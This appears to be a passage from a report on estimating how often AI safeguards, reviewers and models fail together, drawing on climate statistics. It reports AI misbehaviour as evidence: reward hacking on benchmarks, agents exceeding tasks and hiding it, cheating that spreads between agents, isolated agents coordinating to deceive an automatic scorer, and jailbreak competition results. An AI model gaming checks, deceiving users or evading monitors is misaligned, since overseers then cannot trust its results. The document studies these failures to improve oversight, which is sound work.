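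The choice of unit also changes marginal probabilities. In November 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, held a public competition to break models' safeguards. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 157,308 of them, or 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A firm should count attempts to estimate how much harmful output to expect, and people to estimate how many attackers will eventually get through.

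When failures follow one another, the assessor also has to choose a time window. In the 2021 guidelines, Bevacqua's team examined whether clusters of rainy periods had preceded 23 landslide events in Portugal. Clusters preceded 70–83% of the deep landslides, over windows of 23 to 90 days, because repeated rain slowly raises the groundwater. They preceded only 7–9% of the shallow ones, over windows of 4 to 25 days. A researcher who looked back only one week would have concluded that clusters of rain hardly matter. An AI assessor studying incidents that strike during recovery from an earlier one should likewise base the window on how long recovery takes.

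A strict threshold for failure limits the analysis to the most serious cases but leaves few to count. Climate researchers often use moderate extremes instead, such as the one-in-ten-year summers in the studies of heat and drought. Similarly, an AI assessor could count every run in which an agent exceeds its permissions, even if it does no damage. But mild failures may coincide more or less often than severe ones, so it is better to score severity and apply the threshold afterwards than to record only a pass or a fail.

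The assessor has to record all the failures on the same units, including units in which nothing went wrong. Ordinary logs often don't allow this. For example, when a filter blocks a request, the reviewer never sees it, so the logs give the joint probability of failure but not how often the reviewer would have failed on the blocked requests. To find out whether the two safeguards are dependent, the company also has to send the reviewer a sample of the requests that the filter blocked.

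### How much data climate researchers need

A joint event is rarer than any of its parts, so it takes more data to estimate. Bevacqua, Suarez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events*, measured how much more data it takes. They used large ensembles, which are sets of many runs of one climate model from slightly different starting points. Every run has the same physics and greenhouse gas levels, but the weather diverges because the atmosphere is chaotic. One of their ensembles had a hundred runs of the 31 years from 1950 to 1980, which gave them 3,100 years of simulated weather.

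They then treated each run as if it were the only record available. Over Southern Asia, the share of warm seasons that were both hot and dry ranged from 2% to 6%, even after they excluded the most extreme tenth of the runs. Researchers with 31 years of data could therefore be far off through chance alone. Estimates differed by a factor of two for extreme rain combined with extreme wind over Portugal, and by a factor of twelve for multi-year droughts in central North America. At individual locations in Southern Asia, the hot-dry share ran from about 0% to 10%, the full range possible for two one-in-ten-year events, so 31 years of data at that scale added almost nothing to what researchers could work out from the marginal probabilities.

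To compare events, they calculated relative uncertainty, which is twice the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the mean estimate. Averaged over the world's land, it was 2.4 for hot and dry seasons and 1.1 for hot seasons alone. They would have needed 132 years of data, more than four times as many as they had, to reduce the relative uncertainty for hot and dry seasons to 1.1.

A textbook formula gives similar results. If an assessor estimates a probability *p* from *n* independent cases, the standard error relative to *p* is

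√((1 – *p*) / (*np*)).

For a one-in-ten-year event and 31 years, twice this value is 1.08, almost exactly the ensemble result for heat. For an event with a probability of 3%, roughly the global average for hot and dry seasons, it is 2.0, somewhat below 2.4, probably because the average includes many places where the combination is much rarer. Most of the extra uncertainty therefore comes from the rarity of joint events. The same formula can be used for AI tests.

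Each added dimension makes the joint event rarer. Bevacqua and colleagues found that uncertainty rose as droughts lengthened from one year to two and then to three. They also studied simultaneous droughts in the world's five main soybean regions. Two successive 31-year periods could show a large rise or fall in such droughts even though the climate had not changed. Combining all hundred runs let them detect the effect of a 2 °C warmer world on droughts in up to four regions at once, but not in all five.

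Uncertainty was also greater where the link between the variables was weaker, because joint events are rarer there. An AI company can therefore detect strong positive dependence between its safeguards fairly quickly, since joint failures are common. If its safeguards fail independently, it will see very few joint failures and need the most data to show that they are independent.

Large ensembles can also contain combinations of extremes that a single run misses. In the first run of one model, the most extreme winter storm over Portugal brought violent wind along the coast but almost no heavy rain. Across all 40 runs, the most extreme storm was deeper and brought both extreme wind and more than 100 millimetres of rain in a day, enough to cause floods and landslides while power lines are down. Planners can prepare for such a storm even though nobody has observed one.

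Adding runs does not correct errors in the climate model. The researchers compared ensembles from seven models. For a 2 °C warmer world, differences between the models contributed about as much uncertainty about hot and dry seasons as chance did, and for a 3 °C warmer world they contributed more.

### Sample sizes for AI tests

Rearranging the formula gives the number of cases an assessor needs. For a relative standard error *r*, it is

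*n* = (1 – *p*) / (*pr*²).

With *r* set at 25%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to one and a half times the estimate, which is precise enough for many decisions. The table applies this to safeguards that each fail in 10% of cases.

| Event | Probability | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard fails | 10% | 144 |
| Two fail together, with positive dependence | 4% | 384 |
| Two fail together, under independence | 1% | 1,584 |
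| Three fail together, under independence | 0.1% | about 16,000 |
| Four fail together, under independence | 0.01% | about 160,000 |

In every row, the assessor can expect to see about 15 of the failures in question. A quick way to judge a study is therefore to count its joint failures, whatever the total number of tests. If there are only four, the relative standard error is about 50%.

Often, none of the tests will produce a joint failure. The upper limit of the 95% interval is then about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, so a thousand tests without a joint failure show only that its probability is likely below 0.3%. If a company multiplied its safeguards' failure rates and got 0.01%, those thousand tests would be consistent with that figure and also with one thirty times as high. Supporting a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a joint failure.

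Detecting a change takes more data than measuring a single rate. Suppose a company updates its model and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the update doubles a failure rate. For a single safeguard whose failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, it needs about 200 tests before the update and 200 after. For a joint failure whose rate rises from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 before and 2,300 after. Bevacqua and colleagues found a smaller gap when they simulated pairs of variables that both became more extreme. When the two variables were uncorrelated, detecting the effect on the joint event took about twice as many observations as detecting it in one variable.

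Testing in stages, as in the audit of the three safeguards, reduces the work. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and a human expert misses 1% of those, for a joint probability of one in 10,000. The assessor still needs 160,000 requests, but a computer can run them all through the filter overnight, and the expert reviews only the 1,600 or so that get through.

### What benchmarks and agent tests record

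Benchmarks are the most convenient source of data because every model attempts the same tasks, but most published results are averages. Gray Swan's tracker, for example, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the automatic check on a task by cheating. Faisal reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In December 2026, the average share of runs with cheating was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. It was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

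Suppose a firm gives each task to two of these models and accepts the work only if their results agree. Cheating can then get through only if both models cheat on the same task. The averages are consistent with a wide range of values for how often that happens.

| Pair of models | Lowest possible joint rate | Under independence | Highest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.8% |
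| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 0% | 0.33% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.7% | 32.0% | 50.9% |

The averages rule out a low joint rate only for the last pair, because two models that each cheat in more than half of their runs must overlap. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, the true joint rate could be zero, or it could be twelve times the rate under independence.

Some more detailed results are public. Gray Swan lets anyone download the data behind its charts, which according to Faisal include a figure for each model in each environment. An assessor can use these figures to see whether two models tend to cheat in the same environments. But there are more than twice as many scenarios as environments, so the figures may not show whether the models cheat in the same scenario. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private to keep them out of models' training data, which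 makes it harder for outsiders to repeat the test and pair the runs themselves.

Even complete records of these runs might include too few joint failures to estimate their rate. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. At a joint rate of 0.33%, 140 paired runs would contain about 0.5 joint failures on average.

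Some researchers do publish whole runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in a well-known set of programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. All the environments and the records of the agents' runs are public, so an assessor can compare two models task by task and count how often both cheated.

Errors in automatic grading can distort a joint rate. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions and mark any cheating, both in the run as a whole and in individual steps. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the grader may miss some cases. Joint failures are missed more often because the grader has to catch both. If a grader independently misses a fifth of each of two failures, it finds only 64% of the cases in which both occurred. False alarms can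 distort the rate even more. If a grader wrongly flags both failures in 0.5% of harmless runs, perhaps because of an unusual writing style, a true joint rate of 0.01% will look about fifty times as high.

Published rates also differ in what they count. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when the instructions did not forbid it. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards institute, had found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. Part of the gap arises because the 37.1% is a share of successful runs only. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so runs that succeeded by cheating made up 15.4% of all runs, which is still about fifty times the NIST figure. Differences in models, test conditions and detection methods may also have contributed.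 NIST reused old logs, with different models and numbers of runs for different benchmarks, and cautions that its figures describe what its tool detected. Multiplying a failure rate from one study by a rate from the other would therefore combine figures that don't describe the same cases.

### Incident databases and expert judgement

Incident databases cover real use, which benchmarks only imitate, but they rarely show how many cases went well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, or 57%, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. That percentage is not the probability of deception given overreach, because the list contains only incidents that someone found, reported and considered worth including. The compilers found more than 100 cheating solutions in their own tests and included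 only the most interesting, and a cheat with a cover-up probably seemed more interesting than one without. They also rely mostly on public reports, and say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

A database of failures can mislead even if it is complete. Suppose that agents exceed their task in 10% of runs and, independently, deceive their users in 10%, so that both happen in 1% of runs. The database then contains the 19% of runs with at least one of these failures. Deception occurs in a tenth of the listed runs where the agent exceeded its task, but in all the other listed runs, since they would not be listed otherwise. Each failure therefore appears to make the other less likely, although the two are independent. To avoid this error, an assessor needs at least a sample of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

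Larger collections add the problem of duplicates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model gives each report one or more labels. The published counts for 13 categories add up to 4,902, so overlaps are common. But an overlap may be one failure under two names, as when an agent deletes a folder nobody asked it to touch and the report is labeled both "destructive" and "overeager". Two users may also describe the same fault in the same product, or one user may post about it on two sites.

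Climate researchers have similar trouble with disaster records. Kornhuber and colleagues report that databases often assign a disaster to a single hazard, so a cyclone's wind, rain and storm surge are recorded under one heading. In EM-DAT, an international disaster database, about 19% of entries involve several hazards. The true share is probably higher, because EM-DAT often splits one such disaster into several entries. Databases also omit events too small to meet their threshold for inclusion, although a series of them can do serious damage. It would help to give each event the same identifier in every database and to record how hazards interacted, as a recent database for the French Alps does. AI incident databases could do both, and also record the number of similar runs in the same period.

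Where records are lacking, assessors can ask experts, as modellers of AI-enabled cyberattacks do. Experts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, but their estimates are hard to check. Experts who have read the same papers may also share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

An assessor can combine expert judgement with test results by treating the judgement as imaginary tests. If experts estimate a 1% chance of joint failure and consider their opinion worth about 100 tests, the assessor starts with one failure in 100 imaginary tests. After 1,000 real tests without a joint failure, the combined estimate is one in 1,100, or 0.09%. If the experts consider their opinion worth 10,000 tests, the same results lower the estimate only to 0.9%. The assessor should therefore publish the weight given to the experts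 along with the result.

### Repeated runs as an ensemble

An assessor can run the same agent on the same task thousands of times, with small random differences in each run. This resembles a large ensemble of climate model runs, but it has the advantage that the agent tested can be the same one customers use, whereas a climate model only simulates the climate.

The tasks, however, are still simulated, and repeating them does not add new ones. If some scenarios tempt an agent to cheat and others don't, further runs of the same scenario mostly confirm what the first few showed. When *n* runs consist of *m* repeats of each scenario, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, they are worth only about

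*n* / (1 + (*m* – 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 25 scenarios, 40 repeats of each and a correlation of 0.5, a thousand runs are worth about 49. Ten times as many repeats would raise that to 50. If the assessor instead spread the thousand runs over 250 scenarios with four repeats each, they would be worth 400.

Repeats are more useful for estimating how failures coincide within a scenario. Suppose two AI reviewers each examine the same faulty piece of code ten times, and one misses the fault eight times and the other five times. If neither sees the other's work and their random errors are unrelated, both will miss this fault in about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of cases. Averaging such products over many faults gives the overall probability that both reviewers miss a fault, including any dependence that arises because some faults are harder than others. The reviewers can therefore be tested separately.

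Agents that can influence one another should not be counted as independent cases. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the checker had accepted the result, 94% of them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. It is therefore safest to count each whole network as one case, and the assessor needs many separate networks to estimate how often cheating takes over.

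Attempts to keep runs separate can fail. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. An assessor who counted them as 1,200 independent runs would have greatly overstated the precision of the results. Searching the logs for shared files and messages is worthwhile before calculating any confidence interval.

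Climate researchers compare several models because more runs of one model cannot reveal its errors. AI evaluators could likewise have different teams build separate sets of test scenarios. If two sets give joint failure rates of 1% and 5%, and both estimates are precise, more runs will not show which is closer to the rate in deployment.

### Extrapolating rare behaviour

Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size, so researchers have tried to estimate their probability from more common ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied single words or word fragments that small models almost never produced. The most accurate method was importance sampling, which selects inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects the estimate for that selection. It performed better than random sampling, but it requires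 access to the model's internal calculations and a precise description of the inputs the model will receive.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) extended forecasts to realistic misbehaviour. They estimated the probability that each prompt in a test would elicit a given behaviour. Most prompts had a tiny probability, but a few had a much larger one, and the largest probability rose predictably as the number of prompts increased. If *p* is this largest probability, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies –ln *p* by roughly the same factor.

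Suppose that *p* is 0.01% among 100 prompts and 0.1% among 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplies –ln *p* by 0.75, from 9.2 to 6.9. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives a probability of 0.56% for the most susceptible of 10,000 prompts, 2.1% for 100,000 and 5.4% for a million. The researchers used this method to forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

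*Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related question of how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. Simple extrapolation can go badly wrong. Suppose that half of a set of forbidden requests succeed in one attempt out of ten, and the other half in one out of 10,000. After a hundred attempts at each request, about 50% have succeeded at least once, and the curve of this percentage against the number of attempts looks flat. After 10,000 attempts, the figure is 82%. The researchers fitted a distribution to the success rates of individual requests, instead of a curve to the average, and used more of their attempts on the hardest requests. Their predictions from limited data were more accurate than the standard methods' predictions.

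All of these methods forecast one behaviour at a time. An assessor who extrapolated a model's rate of dangerous answers to a million prompts and then multiplied it by the filter's average miss rate would again be assuming independence. The filter may be especially good or bad at catching the prompts most likely to produce dangerous answers. A better approach is to estimate both probabilities for each prompt, multiply them, and extrapolate the products. The forecast holds only for prompts like those tested, so forecasting an attack would require testing attackers' prompts.

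## Measuring how often AI failures coincide

Once an assessor has recorded two failures on the same cases, they can start by counting how often both occur together. Suppose a company plants one fault in each of 1,000 code changes and sends every change to two AI reviewers that work separately.

| | B misses the fault | B finds the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses the fault | 40 | 60 | 100 |
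| A finds the fault | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each reviewer misses 10% of the faults, so under independence both would miss 1%. In fact both miss 4%.

### Measures of dependence

Statisticians have several ways to express the dependence in such a table.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to independence | 4% / (10% × 10%) | 4 | 1 |
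| Conditional miss rate | 40 / 100 | 40% | 10% |
| Odds ratio | (40 × 840) / (60 × 60) | 9.3 | 1 |
| Correlation (φ) | (40 × 840 – 60 × 60) / √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900) | 0.33 | 0 |

The ratio to independence shows how far off an assessor would be if they multiplied the two miss rates to estimate how often both reviewers miss the same fault. The conditional miss rate shows how much a second reviewer helps. B finds 90% of all faults, but only 60% of those that A missed. The odds ratio compares B's odds of missing a fault that A missed, 40 to 60, with its odds of missing one that A found, 60 to 840. The correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each miss counted as 1 and each find as 0.

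These measures can move in different directions. Suppose two better reviewers each miss only 1% of faults but have the same odds ratio of 9.3. Both reviewers then miss the same 0.08% or so of faults. The ratio to independence has doubled to 8, while the conditional miss rate has dropped to 8% and the correlation to 0.07. The correlation also cannot reach 1 when the reviewers have different miss rates. If A misses 10% of faults and B misses 1%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.30, even if A misses every fault that B misses. Publishing the four counts is therefore best, because readers can use them to calculate whichever measure they need.

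With 40 joint misses in 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 2.9% to 5.4%. If the misses were independent, the rate would be 1%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the excess. The interval should be wider if the changes come from only a few projects, because similar code tends to produce similar mistakes. Without paired records, the company would know only that the rate is between 0% and 10%.

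### Splitting the cases by difficulty

A ratio of 4 does not explain why the reviewers miss the same faults. Suppose that, before the test, an engineer marked 200 of the changes as hard to review and 800 as easy.

| Group | Changes | A misses | B misses | Both miss, under independence within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 90 | 90 | 40.5 |
| Easy | 800 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 40.6 |

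Each reviewer misses 45% of the faults in hard changes. If their misses are independent within that group, the expected number of joint misses is 200 × 0.45 × 0.45, or 40.5. The easy changes add only about 0.1, which brings the total to 40.6. The company observed 40, so shared difficulty explains the whole excess.

An assessor estimating harm should still use the joint failure rate of 4%, because the 40 undetected faults harm users whether or not they can be explained statistically. The split helps in deciding what to do. Replacing B with another reviewer that also misses 45% of the hard faults would change little, but if a person also checked the 200 hard changes and caught 90% of the faults both reviewers had missed, only about four would get through.

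The split also helps predict the joint rate in other codebases. The same reviewers would both miss about 1% of faults in a codebase where 5% of changes are hard, and about 8% where 40% are hard.

The software researchers Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule for independently written programs. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that write and check code. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that two systems fail on a given case, which vary from case to case. If nothing but the difficulty of the case links their failures, then over all cases

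P(both fail) = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*),

where E is the average and Cov the covariance, which is positive if the cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. For the two reviewers, the product of the averages is 0.01 and the covariance is about 0.031, which gives the 4.1% in the table.

The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that teams forced to use different methods could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose a reviewer C misses 5% of the faults in hard changes and 11.25% of those in easy ones, perhaps because it runs the code instead of reading it. It still misses 10% overall, but only about 0.6% of faults would get past both A and C.

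Ghanem also proposes a test for an AI system that checks code from a related model. The assessor divides the checker's miss rate on the related model's faults by its miss rate on faults from another source. If the checker misses 30% of the related model's faults and 10% of faults that people planted, the ratio is 3. The two sets of faults should be about equally hard to find, or the ratio will partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

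### Shared wrong answers on quizzes

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, because leaderboards give every model the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

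On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

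Unlike the measures for the code reviewers, this one covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. It matters for voting because two mistaken models can outvote a third model only if they make the same mistake. The chance rate of one in three assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose instead that on every question 70% of wrong answers go to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the last. Models that choose independently would then agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, of the questions both get wrong. Part of the 60% may therefore come from some wrong options being more tempting than others.

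Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by having 20 models rate 60 résumés. They assumed that each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had decided independently, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If they had all used one model, it would have been 75%. Some of the 20% probably suited the job poorly, so it may not have been an error for every firm to reject them. Suitability plays the same role here as difficulty does in code review.

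In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adapted error consistency, which is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, minus the share expected under independence, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. For the two code reviewers, this is (0.88 – 0.82) / (1 – 0.82), or 0.33, which equals the correlation because the reviewers have the same miss rate. Their version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

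Researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. The similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend.

When Goel and colleagues used nine models to grade other models' free-text answers, the graders favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had been right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% of the time, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

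### The choice of baseline

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenged the baselines in both of these studies in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, where monoculture means that models agree more than they would if they were independent. They pointed out that neither baseline allowed for some questions being harder than others, so two unrelated models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones would look as if they shared errors.

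They therefore fitted an item response model, a tool from educational testing. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

Φ(*a*θ + *d*),

where θ is the model's ability, *d* reflects how easy the question is, *a* reflects how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. They then measured how strongly the models' remaining errors were correlated. On both leaderboards, allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The code reviewers' excess of joint misses disappeared in the same way once the changes were divided into hard and easy.

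The engineer in that example, however, marked the hard changes before the test. An item response model instead infers difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide shared errors. In the extreme, an assessor could sort the code changes into the four cells of the first table. Within each cell, a given reviewer either catches every fault or misses every fault, so there is no dependence left to find. Jo and colleagues prove that for any set of *m* models, at most 2*ᵐ* groups of questions are enough to make the models' right and wrong answers look independent.

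A milder version of the problem appeared in Jo and colleagues' data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models looked uncorrelated, because any question that they all got wrong counted as difficult. When the researchers added models from other companies, some of these questions turned out to be difficult mainly for OpenAI's models, and the correlation reappeared. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when nearly all the available models share them. On HELM, the researchers could not tell whether the models were truly independent or too alike for the method to work. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, they concluded that some shared errors were real, because the models formed clusters that matched their developers and families better than they matched any subject.

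One way to avoid this circularity is to measure difficulty without AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used 1,000 problems about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each problem, and Kohli treated disagreement among them as a sign of difficulty. Nine models from seven families then solved the same problems. All nine got 51 of them wrong, where independence predicts fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula that discounts repeated runs of one scenario, nine votes with this correlation are worth only

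9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39),

or about 2.2 independent votes.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the problems, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the roughly 94% predicted if the judges were independent. How hard the problems were for people explained only 6.8% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the problems into finer groups. But where the hundred people were almost evenly split, a "wrong" answer may have been a minority view rather than a mistake.

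Kohli's result is compatible with that of Jo and colleagues, because questions that confuse models may not confuse people. If every model fails on a question that people find easy, an item response model rates the question as hard, while Kohli's method counts a shared error. An assessor deciding whether to add a human reviewer should use difficulty for people, to find out whether people would catch what the models miss. Difficulty estimated from many different models is more useful for choosing between two AI reviewers, because it shows whether the two share errors beyond those common to most models.

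Changing the type of judge may not reduce shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster automatic judges. The language models also made nearly all the confident errors that one decision model made.

### Independently written programs

Long before language models, engineers hoped that separately written programs would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote decides each output. Knight and Leveson tested whether the errors were independent in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

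Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. Using 23 models in five agent systems and three programming languages, they produced 48 programs that passed the original 200 admission tests. Of these, 27 never failed on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

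Using different languages did not prevent programs from failing together. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. An item response model might label the affected inputs as difficult, but the 27 programs that never failed handled them correctly.

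Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. About 68% of the groups never failed. The others failed 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, presumably because at least two of their three programs had made the mistake with the circle.

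Measuring how common such mistakes are requires more than one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions to 224 contest problems, written by twelve models in five languages with three styles of prompt. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, and their failures are independent, the expected number of tests that both fail is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than that.

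The researchers analysed edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, separately so that a few difficult tests would not dominate the results. The share for edge cases was 71.8%. The number of joint failures was on average 2.04 standard deviations above the prediction for ordinary tests and 3.39 for edge cases, and the researchers conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. But the number of standard deviations equals φ√(*T* – 1), where φ is the correlation and *T* is the number of tests, so it grows with more tests even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and, on average, about 21 edge cases. The two averages therefore correspond to correlations of very roughly 0.7 and 0.8, so much of the apparent increase comes from the larger number of tests.

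Voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, which was 43% and 44% of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt hardly affected how often programs failed together, while changing the model had the largest effect. A company that asks one model for five solutions in different styles can therefore expect less protection than one that asks several models.

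### Harmful responses

Evidence from quizzes and programming tasks does not show how often harmful responses coincide, because mistakes on those tasks show a lack of ability, whereas a model that helps with a harmful request may be able to refuse. Direct evidence on harmful responses is much scarcer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave the same 6,000 prompts to seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. An eighth model judged whether each response complied with a malicious request.

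Each model responded harmfully to between 1.5% and 6.2% of the prompts. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 18 (3.5%) drew one from all seven. The researchers conclude that harm depends on the model as well as the prompt, so a filter that checks only the prompt cannot predict which models will fail.

The same data also reveal strong dependence. Multiplying the published rates for the seven models gives the numbers expected under independence.

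| Models that respond harmfully | Prompts observed | Prompts under independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,491 | about 4,630 |
| Exactly one | 159 | about 1,230 |
| Two or more | 350 | about 140 |
| All seven | 18 | 0.0000002 |

The 18 prompts in the last row are also among the 350. An attacker who can try all seven models has 509 working prompts, instead of the roughly 1,370 there would be if the models failed independently. But a company that relies on one model to refuse prompts that another accepts gets less protection than it would in that case.

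Models from the same family were especially likely to fail on the same prompts, so they offered little protection against one another's failures. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models responded harmfully and none of the other four models did. All seven models failed on another 18 prompts, so the three Gemma models failed together on at least 61. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on about one prompt.

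Here too, part of the dependence comes from differences between the prompts. Nearly half were ordinary requests, which gave the models little chance to do harm. But even if all the harmful responses had come from the 3,178 prompts labeled malicious, and the models had failed independently on those, the expected number of prompts on which all seven fail would be only about 0.00001. Some malicious prompts are presumably also harder to recognise or refuse than others, and a finer baseline would allow for that.

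In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, treating a safe response as a correct answer. An assessor could use such a fit to calculate how often two models should both fail, given the difficulty of each prompt, and then look for pairs that fail together more often than that. The calculation would need more than one scale, because a single factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities, while three factors explained 77%. The three factors were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context.

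The figures from Mishra and colleagues are an early indication. The seven models they tested date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 27 billion parameters, so current leading models may behave differently. The judging model agreed with each of two human annotators on at least 92% of a sample, but if it wrongly flagged several responses to the same prompt, those errors would make the dependence look stronger. The prompts came from existing collections, so the figures don't cover attackers who adapt a prompt until it defeats several models.

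### Choosing models that fail on different cases

A company that has paired records for several candidate reviewers can choose the pair with the lowest joint miss rate, but that pair's measured rate will usually be lower than its true rate. With 38 candidates there are 703 pairs. If every pair had a true joint miss rate of 1%, a test on 1,000 faults would produce about ten joint misses for a typical pair but perhaps only two for the pair with the fewest. The company should therefore test the chosen pair again on new cases.

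Paired records are often unavailable, so it would be useful to predict shared errors from something easier to collect. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do so using ordinary text. They gathered repeated responses by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the responses of two models compressed together. If C(*x*) is the length of a text after compression and *xy* is two texts joined together, the distance between them is

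(C(*xy*) – min(C(*x*), C(*y*))) / max(C(*x*), C(*y*)).

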